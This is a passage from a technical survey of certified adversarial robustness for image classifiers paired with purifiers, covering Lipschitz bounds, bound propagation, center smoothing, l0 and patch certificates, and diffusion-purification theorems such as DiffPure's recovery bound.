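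An averaging filter, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1, has L = 1 in l∞, because an average of changes no larger than ε is no larger than ε. In l2, if the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, L is the largest spectral norm of the filter's response at any frequency, a closed formula used in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (Shukla and Nair, 2026). For the mean of three neighbours in a row, the response at frequency ω is (1 + 2 cos ω)/3. The response is 1 for a uniform change in brightness and −1/3 for the finest alternating pattern, so L = 1 even though the filter cuts that pattern to a third of its amplitude. If the filter instead averages only the pixels that exist at a border, the weights given to some pixels there add up to more than 1 across all the averages, and L in l2 rises slightly above 1.

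Clipping each value to the range from 0 to 1 never increases the difference between two values, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1 in every l_p norm. Clipping is a projection onto a box, and projection onto any convex set has L = 1 in l2. Projection onto a non-convex set, such as the outputs of a generative network, has no such guarantee, because two inputs on either side of a point midway between two points in the set can be projected to different points, however close the inputs are.

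### Rounding

Rounding to levels spaced s apart has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two values on either side of a threshold end up s apart however close they start. But rounding moves each value by at most s/2, so the displacement bound ρ is s/2 in l∞ and s√d/2 in l2. For a CIFAR-10 image rounded to 8 levels, that is 0.07 in l∞ and 3.96 in l2. The l2 bound is larger than any certified radius f is likely to have.

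A bound for one particular image can be much tighter. Suppose the purifier rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, and let tᵢ be the distance of pixel i from the threshold. Flipping that pixel uses tᵢ² of an l2 attacker's squared budget ε². The attacker can therefore flip at most k pixels, where k is the largest number for which the k smallest tᵢ² sum to at most ε². The rounded image then moves by at most √k.

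If every pixel of the clean image x is 0 or 1, each flip uses 0.25 of the squared l2 budget. An l2 budget of 1.5 therefore allows 9 flips, which move the rounded image by 3 in l2 distance, twice the size of the attack. Under an l∞ budget below 0.5, no pixel can flip, so P(x + δ) = x and the pipeline keeps its prediction even if f has no certificate.

### Why a global constant cannot enlarge the radius

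None of the filters above has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, and a purifier that preserves clean images cannot have one. If P leaves two different clean images unchanged, it preserves the distance between them, so L ≥ 1. If it moves each of them by c, the distance D between them shrinks by at most 2c, so L ≥ 1 − 2c/D.

Suppose f gives the two images different classes, each with certified radius R > c. The two certified balls cannot overlap, so D ≥ 2R and L ≥ 1 − c/R. The Lipschitz formula from the previous section then gives

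(R − c)/L ≤ (R − c)/(1 − c/R) = R

This radius is no larger than the one f certifies without a purifier. A larger radius, such as the 1.4 in the earlier table, requires either a constant that holds only near x or an image that P moves much less than it moves images of other classes. A local constant is enough because the proof only compares x with attacked versions of x.

### Learned denoisers

The standard bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, explains that a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm and that most activation functions, including ReLU, have constant 1. Twenty linear layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

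The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound because it is reached only if every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the product is 4, but the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their actual constant is 1. For denoisers that estimate the noise N(x) and subtract it from x, the usual bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of N, so the bound is never below 1.

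Many programs estimate the layer norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above, such as Gram iteration.

Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The constant is finite if pixel values stay between 0 and 1, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This matters for diffusion purifiers because they often contain attention layers.

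The alternative is to train a *non-expansive* network, one with L ≤ 1. Researchers study such denoisers mainly for image restoration, where an algorithm applies the same denoiser many times and the results must converge. According to *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025), the usual approach is to add a penalty to the training loss when the constant is too large, because building the limit into the architecture is difficult. *Convergent Primal-Dual Plug-and-Play Image Restoration* (2025) reviews a penalty of this type that is computed for each training image and includes a safety margin. The loss in quality can be small. In *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (2025), a Lipschitz constraint on part of the denoiser made results slightly worse at trained noise levels but less variable between noise draws.

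A penalty on training images does not guarantee a bound on how far the output can move for other images, and an attacker will look for those images. Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction*, found that restoration with two denoisers trained with such a penalty diverged in some cases, despite the denoisers' stated convergence guarantees.

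Strict limits on each layer prove a bound on how far a denoiser's output can move, but they can ruin the denoiser. Shukla and Nair rescaled every convolution of DnCNN, a standard denoiser, to a norm of exactly 1. On colour photographs with noise of standard deviation 15/255, its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where higher is better) fell from 33.63 to 24.84 dB. The noisy images have a PSNR of about 24.6 dB, so the rescaled network removed almost no noise. This is probably because a layer whose largest singular value is 1 shrinks its input in most other directions, and the shrinkage multiplies from layer to layer. Shukla and Nair's own design, which alternates wavelet thresholding with convolutions, reached 32.74 dB, against 33.85 dB for Restormer, an unconstrained transformer.

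### Guarantees that hold part of the input fixed

Neither of the two 2026 denoisers has a proven Lipschitz constant of 1 when used as a purifier. The denoiser of Sinha and colleagues replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels around it, using weights that a network chooses from a reference image. The weight matrix is symmetric, with non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, which guarantees a spectral norm of 1. But this guarantee is for a fixed reference image, and a purifier would normally compute the weights from the image it receives, which the attacker controls.

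Making a denoiser's weights depend on its input can raise its Lipschitz constant above 1. In a two-pixel example, the denoiser moves each pixel toward the other by a share w = ½·exp(−u²) of their difference, where u is that difference divided by a fixed scale. If w were held fixed, the map would be non-expansive. Because w depends on the input, the difference after denoising is proportional to u(1 − exp(−u²)), whose slope reaches 1.45, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.45.

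Shukla and Nair's proof has a similar gap. Each of their 30 layers mixes its input with the original noisy image y, in proportions 1 − α and α, and they prove that the layer is contractive while y stays fixed. An attack on a purifier changes y as well. Let a_k be the distance between the outputs of layer k with and without the attack. Since the convolution in each layer may stretch distances by almost 1/(1 − α), the proof gives only

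a_k ≤ a_{k−1} + α/(1 − α) · ‖δ‖

With α = 0.5 throughout and a₀ = ‖δ‖, the bound after 30 layers is 31‖δ‖, though the actual change may be far smaller. If each convolution had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, a_k would never exceed ‖δ‖ and the denoiser would be non-expansive in y, but it would probably lose some quality.

### Propagating bounds through both stages

Bound propagation treats the purifier and f as one network. It starts from the set of all inputs within the attack budget and computes, layer by layer, a region that contains every possible output. If the leading class still has the highest score everywhere in the final region, the pipeline is certified at that budget without a separate L or R.

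The simplest version keeps an interval for each value. A linear layer with weights W turns intervals of half-width r into intervals of half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative endpoint with zero. More precise versions bound each value by linear functions of the input instead of constants.

Joint propagation can certify a larger radius than separate Lipschitz constants because the purifier may remove exactly the changes to which f is sensitive. Suppose P replaces two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with their mean, and the leading class of f wins by 0.5 + y₁ − y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the purified pixels. Since y₁ and y₂ are always equal, the margin stays at 0.5 and no attack changes the prediction. Separate constants give a radius of only 0.25, because P has L = 1 in l∞ and the bound therefore allows the margin to change by 2ε. Intervals also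 give 0.25, because they do not preserve the equality of y₁ and y₂. Linear bounds retain y₁ = y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the two terms cancel and the proof holds for every ε.

Joint propagation also gives tighter bounds because it considers only inputs near one image. Many ReLUs provably stay on or stay off for all of those inputs, and so act linearly. A global Lipschitz constant has to allow for every combination of on and off ReLUs.

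The method stops scaling when too many ReLUs are undecided, meaning they could be either on or off. For each one, propagation must either use an approximate region, which loosens the bounds at every later layer, or split into two cases. Thirty undecided ReLUs give about a billion cases. A denoiser layer with 64 channels has 65,536 units for a CIFAR-10 image, so two such layers exceed the 100,000 or so neurons that complete methods could handle in the survey by Li and colleagues. A diffusion purifier also runs its network repeatedly, so looseness from one step enlarges the region for the next.

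### Pretrained classifiers

The downstream classifier is often a pretrained network that also lacks a useful Lipschitz bound. Loose estimates are part of the reason, but the network's true Lipschitz constant can also be large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image, and it falls from 10.2 to 0 within an l2 distance of about 0.07. Any valid Lipschitz constant for that network's scores must therefore be at least 10.2/(√2 · 0.07), or about 103.

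*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) certifies that the system rejects an attack, not that its prediction stays the same. If the scores have Lipschitz constant K and the attack budget is ε, rejecting every input with a margin up to √2·Kε leaves only inputs with a certified radius above ε. A successful attack within the budget cannot have such a radius, for the reason given in the first section. The method works for a purified pipeline if K is the Lipschitz constant of the purifier and classifier combined.

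A valid global K makes the guarantee complete, but Zhang and colleagues call such bounds vacuous for standard networks and use local estimates instead, which can be too small. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every successful attack they tested within the budget, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections had a proof. At an l2 budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. This fell to 32.2% after the classifier was adversarially trained.

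### Center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, bound the output of any map without looking inside it. The map may be a diffusion purifier, a face detector or anything else whose outputs have a distance between them. Their algorithm replaces P by a smoothed version P̄:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to n copies of x and purify each copy.
2. Return the purified copy with the smallest median distance to the others. This is P̄(x).
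3. Purify n fresh noisy copies and check that about half of them fall in the ball around P̄(x) that held half of the first batch. If too few do, abstain.

To certify P̄ against an l2 budget ε, the algorithm purifies m further noisy copies of x and measures their distances from P̄(x). Let r be the distance that a share q of them do not exceed, where

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ) + √(ln(1/α₂)/2m)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, Δ is an allowance for sampling error, and α₂ is the probability that the estimate of r is wrong. Any attack within ε then moves the smoothed output by at most 3r.

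The lemma on Gaussian noise in the previous section implies that if noisy copies of x land in some set with probability p, noisy copies of any x′ within ε of x land in it with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). The first term of q is chosen so that the ball of radius r around P̄(x) still contains more than ½ + Δ of the purified copies of x′. The ball around P̄(x′) contains at least ½ − Δ of the same copies. These shares total more than 1, so the two balls share a point, and by the triangle inequality the distance between their centres is at most the sum of their radii.

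The first radius is r. The second is at most 2r because P̄(x′) must be one of the sampled outputs, which may not include the best possible centre. Any two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any sampled point in the best ball covers the whole of the best ball. The argument uses only symmetry and the triangle inequality, and Kumar and Goldstein extend it to distances that satisfy the triangle inequality up to a constant factor.

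The bound requires a higher q as the ratio ε/σ increases. With Δ = 0.05, α₂ = 0.005 and m = 1,000,000, q is 0.872 at a ratio of 1 and 0.985 at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 3, q exceeds 1, so there is no bound.

### Combining the output bound with a radius for f

If f has an l2 radius R at P̄(x) and 3r ≤ R, the pipeline f(P̄(x)) keeps its prediction under every l2 attack within ε, unless it abstains or the sampling fails. Kumar and Goldstein set α₁ = 0.005 for the smoothing step and α₂ = 0.005, for a total failure probability of 0.01. If f's own certificate can also fail, with probability α = 0.001, the total rises to 0.011.

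The certifier estimates r once, so α₂ applies once per certificate. But α₁ applies to every query, because the proof also needs the smoothing step to succeed at the attacked input x′, where the system draws fresh noise each time. An attacker who can submit 200 queries may see one failure on average. To keep the total failure probability for 200 queries at 0.005, the system would need α₁ = 0.000025.

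The condition 3r ≤ R is hard to meet for images. If P returned its input unchanged, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 would lie about 39 apart, and the bound would be about 118, which exceeds the largest distance between any two images, 55.4. With R = 1.0, nearly all purified copies must lie within 0.33 of the centre. Restormer's error at σ = 50/255 in Shukla and Nair's tests corresponds to an l2 distance of about 2.6 over 3,072 values. Any part of that error that is the same in every noisy copy does not count toward r, but nearly all of the error would have to be the same to meet the condition.

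For a single class label, smoothing the label directly, as a later section describes, gives a guarantee at least as strong as center smoothing does, apart from sampling error. Whenever 3r ≤ R, f assigns one class to the whole ball of radius r, which already implies a label certificate larger than ε. Center smoothing is more useful when the purified image itself matters, for example because several programs use it.

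Kumar and Goldstein tested it on such outputs, with fifty random test inputs per setting:

| Map and data | Output distance | Budget ε | n | m | Output bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, CelebA | 1 − overlap of the boxes | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 3r |
| Image generator trained on ImageNet | perceptual distance | 0.01 to 0.05, on 128 latent values | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10r |
| Autoencoders and image reconstruction, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | total variation | 0.2 to 1.0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 3r |

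For the face detector with ε/σ = 2, the median bound stayed below 0.2, so the box for an attacked image overlapped the original box by at least 80%. The generator's bound has a factor of 10 because perceptual distance satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2. Certifying one input took one to three minutes on a single GPU.

The autoencoders and reconstruction networks are the most similar to purifiers. An appendix to *Center Smoothing* also reports l2 bounds for them, with ε/σ = 2. These bounds were smaller than those of a simpler method that averages the outputs, which were 19.04 on MNIST and 37.69 on CIFAR-10. But classifiers usually have l2 radii of about 1, so a bound can be well below 19.04 or 37.69 and still be too large to certify a classifier. Training the networks on noisy images made the bounds smaller.

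## Proofs for attacks that change a few coordinates

The l2 Lipschitz bounds of the previous section give little protection against an l0 attacker, who can change any e values to anything within their range. If values lie between 0 and 1, these changes can add up to an l2 distance of √e, so an l2 radius of 1.0 covers only one changed value. Certifying more requires counting the outputs that a changed pixel can affect, assuming some structure in clean images, or hiding most of the image from each prediction.

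### How many outputs one changed pixel reaches

Let w be the largest number of output coordinates that depend on any single input coordinate. An output can change only if at least one of the inputs it depends on has changed. Each of the attacker's e changed inputs reaches at most w outputs, so

‖P(x + δ) − P(x)‖₀ ≤ w·e

If f tolerates r changed pixels around P(x), the pipeline tolerates r/w, rounded down.

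A 3 × 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the nine pixels in its neighbourhood. Each pixel lies in nine neighbourhoods, so w = 9, and if f tolerates 20 changed pixels, the pipeline tolerates 2. An attacker can reach the bound in a textured region, where turning one dark pixel white may raise the median in all nine neighbourhoods. In a uniform region, the output stays the same until the attacker changes five pixels in one neighbourhood.

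The count also does not measure how far each output moves. If the attacker changes j of the nine values, with j at most 4, the new median lies between the clean values ranked 5 − j and 5 + j. One changed pixel therefore moves each of the nine outputs by at most one rank. If the clean values ranked 4 and 6 are within 0.05 of the median in every neighbourhood, the purified image moves by at most 0.05·√9 = 0.15 in l2, and any f with a larger l2 radius at P(x) keeps its prediction. This condition usually fails at edges, because in a neighbourhood with five dark pixels and four bright ones, changing a single pixel can move the median from dark to bright.

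If each output of a purifier depends on the whole image, w equals the number of pixels. The bound then restricts nothing, because it allows one changed pixel to change every output. Convolutional denoisers reach this point quickly, because k layers of 3 × 3 convolutions spread one pixel over (2k + 1)² outputs. After 16 layers, a pixel at the centre of a CIFAR-10 image can affect all 1,024 positions. A single attention layer can do the same.

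### Recovering a compressible image

A purifier that reads the whole image can still have an l0 guarantee if clean images are approximately sparse in a known basis, meaning that a few coefficients carry most of the l2 norm. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image of n pixels as n frequency coefficients. Natural images are approximately sparse in this basis, which is why JPEG compression works. Let the compressed image x_k be the image rebuilt from the k largest coefficients of x in magnitude, and let the tail be the l2 norm of x − x_k.

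Compressing an attacked image does not remove the attack, because one pixel with an extreme value changes the largest coefficients too. The purifier instead estimates the compressed image and the attack together. It starts from zero for both and repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the estimated attack from the received image, and keep the k largest frequency coefficients of the result.
2. Subtract the estimated image from the received image, and keep the e largest differences as the new estimate of the attack.

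This can work because an image made of few frequencies spreads thinly over many pixels, so it cannot resemble a change to a few pixels. The two differ more clearly as k·e gets smaller relative to n.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, give explicit constants. Suppose every squared entry of the transform matrix is at most c/n, and write μ = √(c·k·e/n). If √27·μ < 1, then after enough steps

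‖P(x + δ) − x_k‖₂ ≤ B · tail, with B = √3·√(1 + 2μ) / (1 − √27·μ)

plus an error that further steps make as small as desired. The bound does not depend on how much the attacker changes each pixel. If f has an l2 radius larger than B · tail at x_k, the pipeline gives every image with up to e changed pixels the class f(x_k). This is a recovery bound centred on the compressed image instead of x, which is why Bafna and colleagues train f on compressed images.

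The condition on μ requires k·e < n/(27c). For the two-dimensional cosine transform, c is about 4, so k·e can be at most 7 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. Bafna and colleagues kept k = 40 coefficients on MNIST, so the explicit theorem does not cover even one changed pixel in their setting. Dhaliwal and Hambrook also prove a variant that allows k·e up to n/(8c), but its error bound is more than twice the l2 norm of the attack, so it cannot show that purifying the image is better than leaving it alone.

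Larger images satisfy the condition more easily but have larger tails. For a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels with a single changed pixel and k·e = 116, B is about 3.8. With a classifier radius of 1.0, the tail must stay below 0.26. An image of average brightness 0.5 has a length of at least 112, so 116 of its 50,176 coefficients would have to capture almost all of that length.

Bafna and colleagues claim a stronger bound, in which the error is of order √(k·e/n) times the tail. Dhaliwal and Hambrook point out that the theorem omits a condition its proof needs, that e is at most of order n/k. The proof has another gap, which Dhaliwal and Hambrook's version shares. Even if every coefficient is nearly correct before the purifier selects the k largest, it doesn't follow that the selected ones are nearly correct too, because a small error can change which coefficients are selected. With k = 1, coefficients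 of 1.00 and 0.99 might become 0.99 and 1.00, and the purifier would then keep the wrong frequency. The stronger bound needs the k-th largest coefficient to be clearly larger than the next.

In practice, recovery is far better than the proofs guarantee. Dhaliwal and Hambrook compared the measured recovery error with the theoretical bound on 500 images from each dataset, with an average of about 1.5 changed values per channel. The average l2 error was 0.27 on CIFAR-10, where the bound was 17.34, and 0.19 on MNIST, where the bound was 9.99. A classifier with a radius near 1 could tolerate these average errors but not errors as large as the bounds.

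Bafna and colleagues report accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, an attack on 30 pixels reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and recovery raised it to 83.1%. Against a stronger attack that varied the number of pixels it changed, recovery raised accuracy from 0% to 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST and to 72.8% on MNIST, although the purifier was given the number of changed pixels in each image. Neither attack accounted for the purifier, so these figures may be well above the true robust accuracy.

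### Voting over separate parts

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) certify a classifier without assuming anything about clean images. They divide the coordinates into T separate parts and train one submodel on each. The submodels vote, and the classifier outputs the class with the most votes. Each coordinate is an input to only one submodel, so changing e coordinates alters at most e votes.

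Suppose the leading class has 40 votes and the runner-up 12. Each vote that the attacker moves to the runner-up reduces the gap of 28 by two, so 14 moves produce a tie at 26 votes each. Hammoudeh and Lowd break ties in favour of the class with the smaller label number. If the leading class wins the tie, the certified radius is 14. If the runner-up wins it, the prediction changes at 14 moves, so the radius is 13, where the leading class is still ahead by 27 to 25. In general, the radius is half the gap, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the gap if the runner-up wins ties. The certificate is deterministic, and no larger radius follows from the vote counts alone.

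This proof still holds with a purifier if each submodel has its own copy that reads only that submodel's coordinates. The copy may fill in a complete image from them, because a changed pixel still affects only one vote. A purifier applied before the division breaks the proof. After a 3 × 3 median filter, one changed pixel can alter nine purified pixels and therefore nine votes, which reduces the radius from 14 to 1. If the purifier reads the whole image, one changed pixel can alter all 52 votes, and the radius falls to 0.

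The best way of dividing an image makes this problem worse. Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels row by row and assign them to the submodels in turn, so each submodel gets pixels from all over the image. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with a random division. But with their 115 submodels, the nine pixels of any 3 × 3 neighbourhood go to nine different submodels. Each submodel also gets only about nine of the 1,024 pixels, so a purifier within one part has little information to use.

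Plain voting ignores votes for classes outside the top two. A run-off adds a second round in which every submodel chooses between those two, so the ignored votes count too. This raised the median certified radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. The median counts misclassified inputs as failures. The table compares the best partition results with random masking, which a later section covers.

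| Dataset | Median radius, random masking | Accuracy | Median radius, partition vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 pixels | 64.7% | 13 pixels | 62.4% |
| MNIST | 10 pixels | 93.1% | 12 pixels | 87.2% |
| Weather | 1 feature | 75.2% | 4 features | 76.1% |
| Ames house prices | 1 feature | 67.2% | 3 features | 65.5% |

The last two datasets are tables of measurements, where a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature or 15% of the true price. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for random masking, which classifies 100,000 masked copies of each image. Training was about ten times slower on one machine.

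Because each submodel trains only on its own coordinates, the radius also holds if the attacker alters the same coordinates throughout the training data. If a part includes a purifier, this guarantee holds only if the purifier was also trained only on that part's coordinates. The parts may overlap, but Hammoudeh and Lowd show that finding the best radius is then NP-hard in general.

### Masking a contiguous patch

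A patch attacker controls every pixel inside one connected region, such as a sticker on a road sign, and may place the region anywhere. This attacker is weaker than an l0 attacker with the same number of pixels. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 separate pixels. An l0 certificate for 25 pixels therefore covers a 5 × 5 patch, but a certificate for the patch does not necessarily cover changes to any 25 pixels.

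Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use the small number of positions to remove the patch completely. They choose a set of masks such that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the recovery error is zero. The difficulty is that the system doesn't know which mask it is. Their algorithm finds a prediction to trust as follows:

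1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these predictions agree with the first mask's prediction, return it.
3. If no prediction passes, return the majority class.

The certificate requires f to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. This condition guarantees that the algorithm returns the correct class for any patch. If all first-round predictions agree, they are correct, because the mask that covers the patch gives the correct class. A wrong first-round prediction fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct class. If the majority prediction is wrong, the mask that covers the patch gives a different prediction.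 All of that mask's second-round predictions are correct, so the algorithm returns the correct class before it reaches step 3.

The proof replaces a bound over infinitely many attacks with a finite check on one clean image, and it does not require a certificate for f. The drawback is that the masks must be large. For a patch of side p and masks spaced s pixels apart, each mask must have a side of at least p + s − 1. On a 224 × 224 image, a 2% patch has a side of about 32 pixels. With six mask positions along each axis, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask has a side of 64, so two masks can hide 16% of the image.

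On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% clean accuracy, because most used classifiers whose internal features each depend on a small region of the image. That design limits how many features a patch can corrupt, as the bound w·e does for a purifier, but it also limits what each feature can detect.

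The l0 certificates are more general than patch certificates but can certify fewer images. Against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certify 40.95% of images, whereas the best dedicated patch defence in their comparison certifies 59.95%. However, their figure holds for any 25 pixels. Patch certificates depend on the patch's shape, and the certified accuracy of one patch defence ranged from 0% to 72.68% across rectangles of 24 pixels.

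The masking proof applies to any classifier, but many classifiers fail its condition. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested the method on German road signs with a 2.4% patch. With two normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images. After training on masked images, the same networks reached 53.5% and 60.0%, losing at most 2.4 points of clean accuracy. The test used 2,000 images and one training run per setting.

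*PatchCURE* (2023) extends the method by applying the masks to a network's intermediate features as well as to images, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts them to images with several labels. The original certificate has to be computed on the clean image, but *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence with certified recovery for images that already contain a patch.

### A certificate for fractional budgets

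Levine and Feizi certify the fractional budgets introduced earlier, with 0 < p < 1, by hiding every exact value from f. For each value, their method divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width Λ with a random offset and gives f only the two ends of the bin that contains the value. An attack that changes a value by t moves it to a different bin with probability t/Λ, or 1 if t exceeds Λ.

A random choice of Λ turns this probability into a curve. Levine and Feizi choose the widths so that it equals t^p/β, where β ≥ 1 is a constant. In a share 1 − 1/β of cases, f learns nothing about the value. The probability that f sees any difference between x and x + δ is then at most D/β, where D = Σ|δᵢ|^p is the p-th-power distance. Each class score lies between 0 and 1, so its average over the random bins changes by at most D/β. The prediction is therefore constant while

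D < β · (leading score − runner-up score) / 2

With β = 18 and average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the bound on D is 5.4. For p = 1/2, this gives a radius of 5.4² ≈ 29 in the quasi-norm. The bound also covers arbitrary changes to 5 coordinates, since changing a coordinate within the range 0 to 1 adds at most 1 to D.

The proof holds for any dependence between the random bins of different pixels. For inputs with finitely many levels, such as ordinary image files, Levine and Feizi therefore replace the random draws with a fixed list of 1,000·β cases. The average over this list can be computed exactly, so the certificate is deterministic. The result holds for any f with scores between 0 and 1, so a purifier may process the binned image without affecting the proof. If the purifier runs before the binning, the proof also needs a bound on how much the purifier can increase D.

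The table below shows the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, each chosen from several models. The third column shows how many arbitrary changes the radius covers, counting each colour channel separately. The last column shows the result of converting an l1 certificate instead.

| p | Radius | Arbitrary changes | Certified accuracy | Converted from l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 3 | 56.74% | 42.69% |
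| 1/2 | 40 | 6 | 42.26% | 28.70% |
| 1/2 | 80 | 8 | 16.28% | 6.98% |
| 1/3 | 90 | 4 | 55.66% | 35.54% |
| 1/3 | 360 | 7 | 44.11% | 24.75% |
| 1/3 | 720 | 8 | 20.84% | 6.07% |

The certified radii stop near 80 for p = 1/2 and 720 for p = 1/3 because the score gap cannot exceed 1. With β = 18, this keeps D below 9, which corresponds to radii of 81 and 729. On 500 ImageNet images, one model with over 50% clean accuracy had a certified radius close to 80 for many of the images at p = 1/2.

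For arbitrary changes, the partition vote is much stronger, with a median radius of 13 whole pixels. The fractional certificate suits slight changes in many places better. At p = 1/2, a radius of 80 covers changing 142 values by one brightness step each, and each value may be in a different pixel. As p approaches 0, even the slightest change counts as much as a complete one, and the method becomes a vote over fixed masked copies of the image. Levine and Feizi found this version somewhat weaker than random masking but much faster.

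## Theorems that diffusion purification returns close to the clean input

The recovery proofs in the previous section assume that a few frequencies describe a clean image well. A diffusion model learns a much more detailed description from examples of clean images. Several papers use this to argue that purification returns an attacked image close to the original, or at least to an image of the same class. Such a theorem would supply the recovery error η(ε) used in the distance formulas.

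### The forward and reverse processes

A diffusion model's forward process gradually turns an image into noise, and its reverse process turns noise back into an image. Time t runs from 0 (the image) to 1 (almost pure noise). At each instant the forward process shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. Starting from an image z, the result at time t is

(z + σξ) / √(1 + σ²)

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and σ grows with t.

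The reverse process uses the *score*, the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which points toward more probable noisy images. Nobody knows the true density, so a network learns the score by predicting the noise added to training images. Each small reverse step scales up the pixel values slightly, moves the image along the score and adds fresh noise. With the true score and infinitely small steps, the reverse process draws a clean image at random according to how probable each one is given the noisy image.

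*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) builds the purifier DiffPure from these two processes. DiffPure adds noise to the received image up to a chosen time t*, then runs the reverse process back to time 0. The paper uses t* = 0.1 against an l∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.15 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on face photographs. With the usual noise schedule, in which the noise rate rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, t* = 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 43/255.

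Their first theorem is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, a measure of how much they differ, falls throughout the forward process. The proof assumes smooth densities that decay quickly. The theorem gives a reason to add noise, but it implies little about any one image. For a single image and its attacked copy, the divergence between the noisy versions is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where δ is the attack and σ is the noise level. For an attack of l2 size 0.5 and σ = 0.17, that is 4.3, and someone who knew both images could tell which one a noisy version came from 93% of the time.

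### From likely recovery to a certified vote

Because a diffusion purifier is random, a recovery theorem can only hold with some probability. A probability above one half is enough for a certificate if the system takes a vote. Suppose f has a certified radius of R at x, and for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

Pr[ ‖P(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ R ] > ½

Then more than half of the purified versions of x + δ receive the class f(x), so an exact majority vote over infinitely many purifications returns f(x) for every attack within ε. The vote is therefore correct under all these attacks whenever f classifies x correctly.

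The attacker chooses δ before the purifier draws its noise, so the inequality only needs to hold for each δ separately. The same random draw need not keep the purified images for every δ in the ball.

A real system takes a finite number of votes n. If the recovery probability is at least r for every attack, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a wrong majority vote by exp(−2n(r − ½)²). With r = 0.6 and 500 purifications, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000, even though a single purification could fail up to 40% of the time.

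### The DiffPure bound

The second theorem of Nie and colleagues bounds the distance to the clean image. It assumes that the score network's output never has a length above S/2, for any image at any time, and that the reverse process runs in continuous time. For an image with d values, with probability at least 1 − q,

‖P(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + σC + γS

where C = √(2d + 4√(d·ln(1/q)) + 4·ln(1/q)) and γ = ½·ln(1 + σ²). The three terms come from the attack, the injected noise and the score.

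To see why, leave out the score at first. The reverse process would then undo the shrinking and add a second dose of noise as large as the first. With the score included,

P(x + δ) − x = δ + σ(ξ₁ + ξ₂) + the total movement due to the score

The proof applies the triangle inequality twice, first to separate the score from the rest and then to separate the attack from the noise. C bounds the length of ξ₁ + ξ₂ with high probability.

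The published score term is too small because the reverse process keeps enlarging the image, which also enlarges the earlier movements due to the score. A strict derivation gives (√(1 + σ²) − 1)·S instead of γS. The two differ by about 3% at t* = 0.1 and by a factor of two at t* = 0.5.

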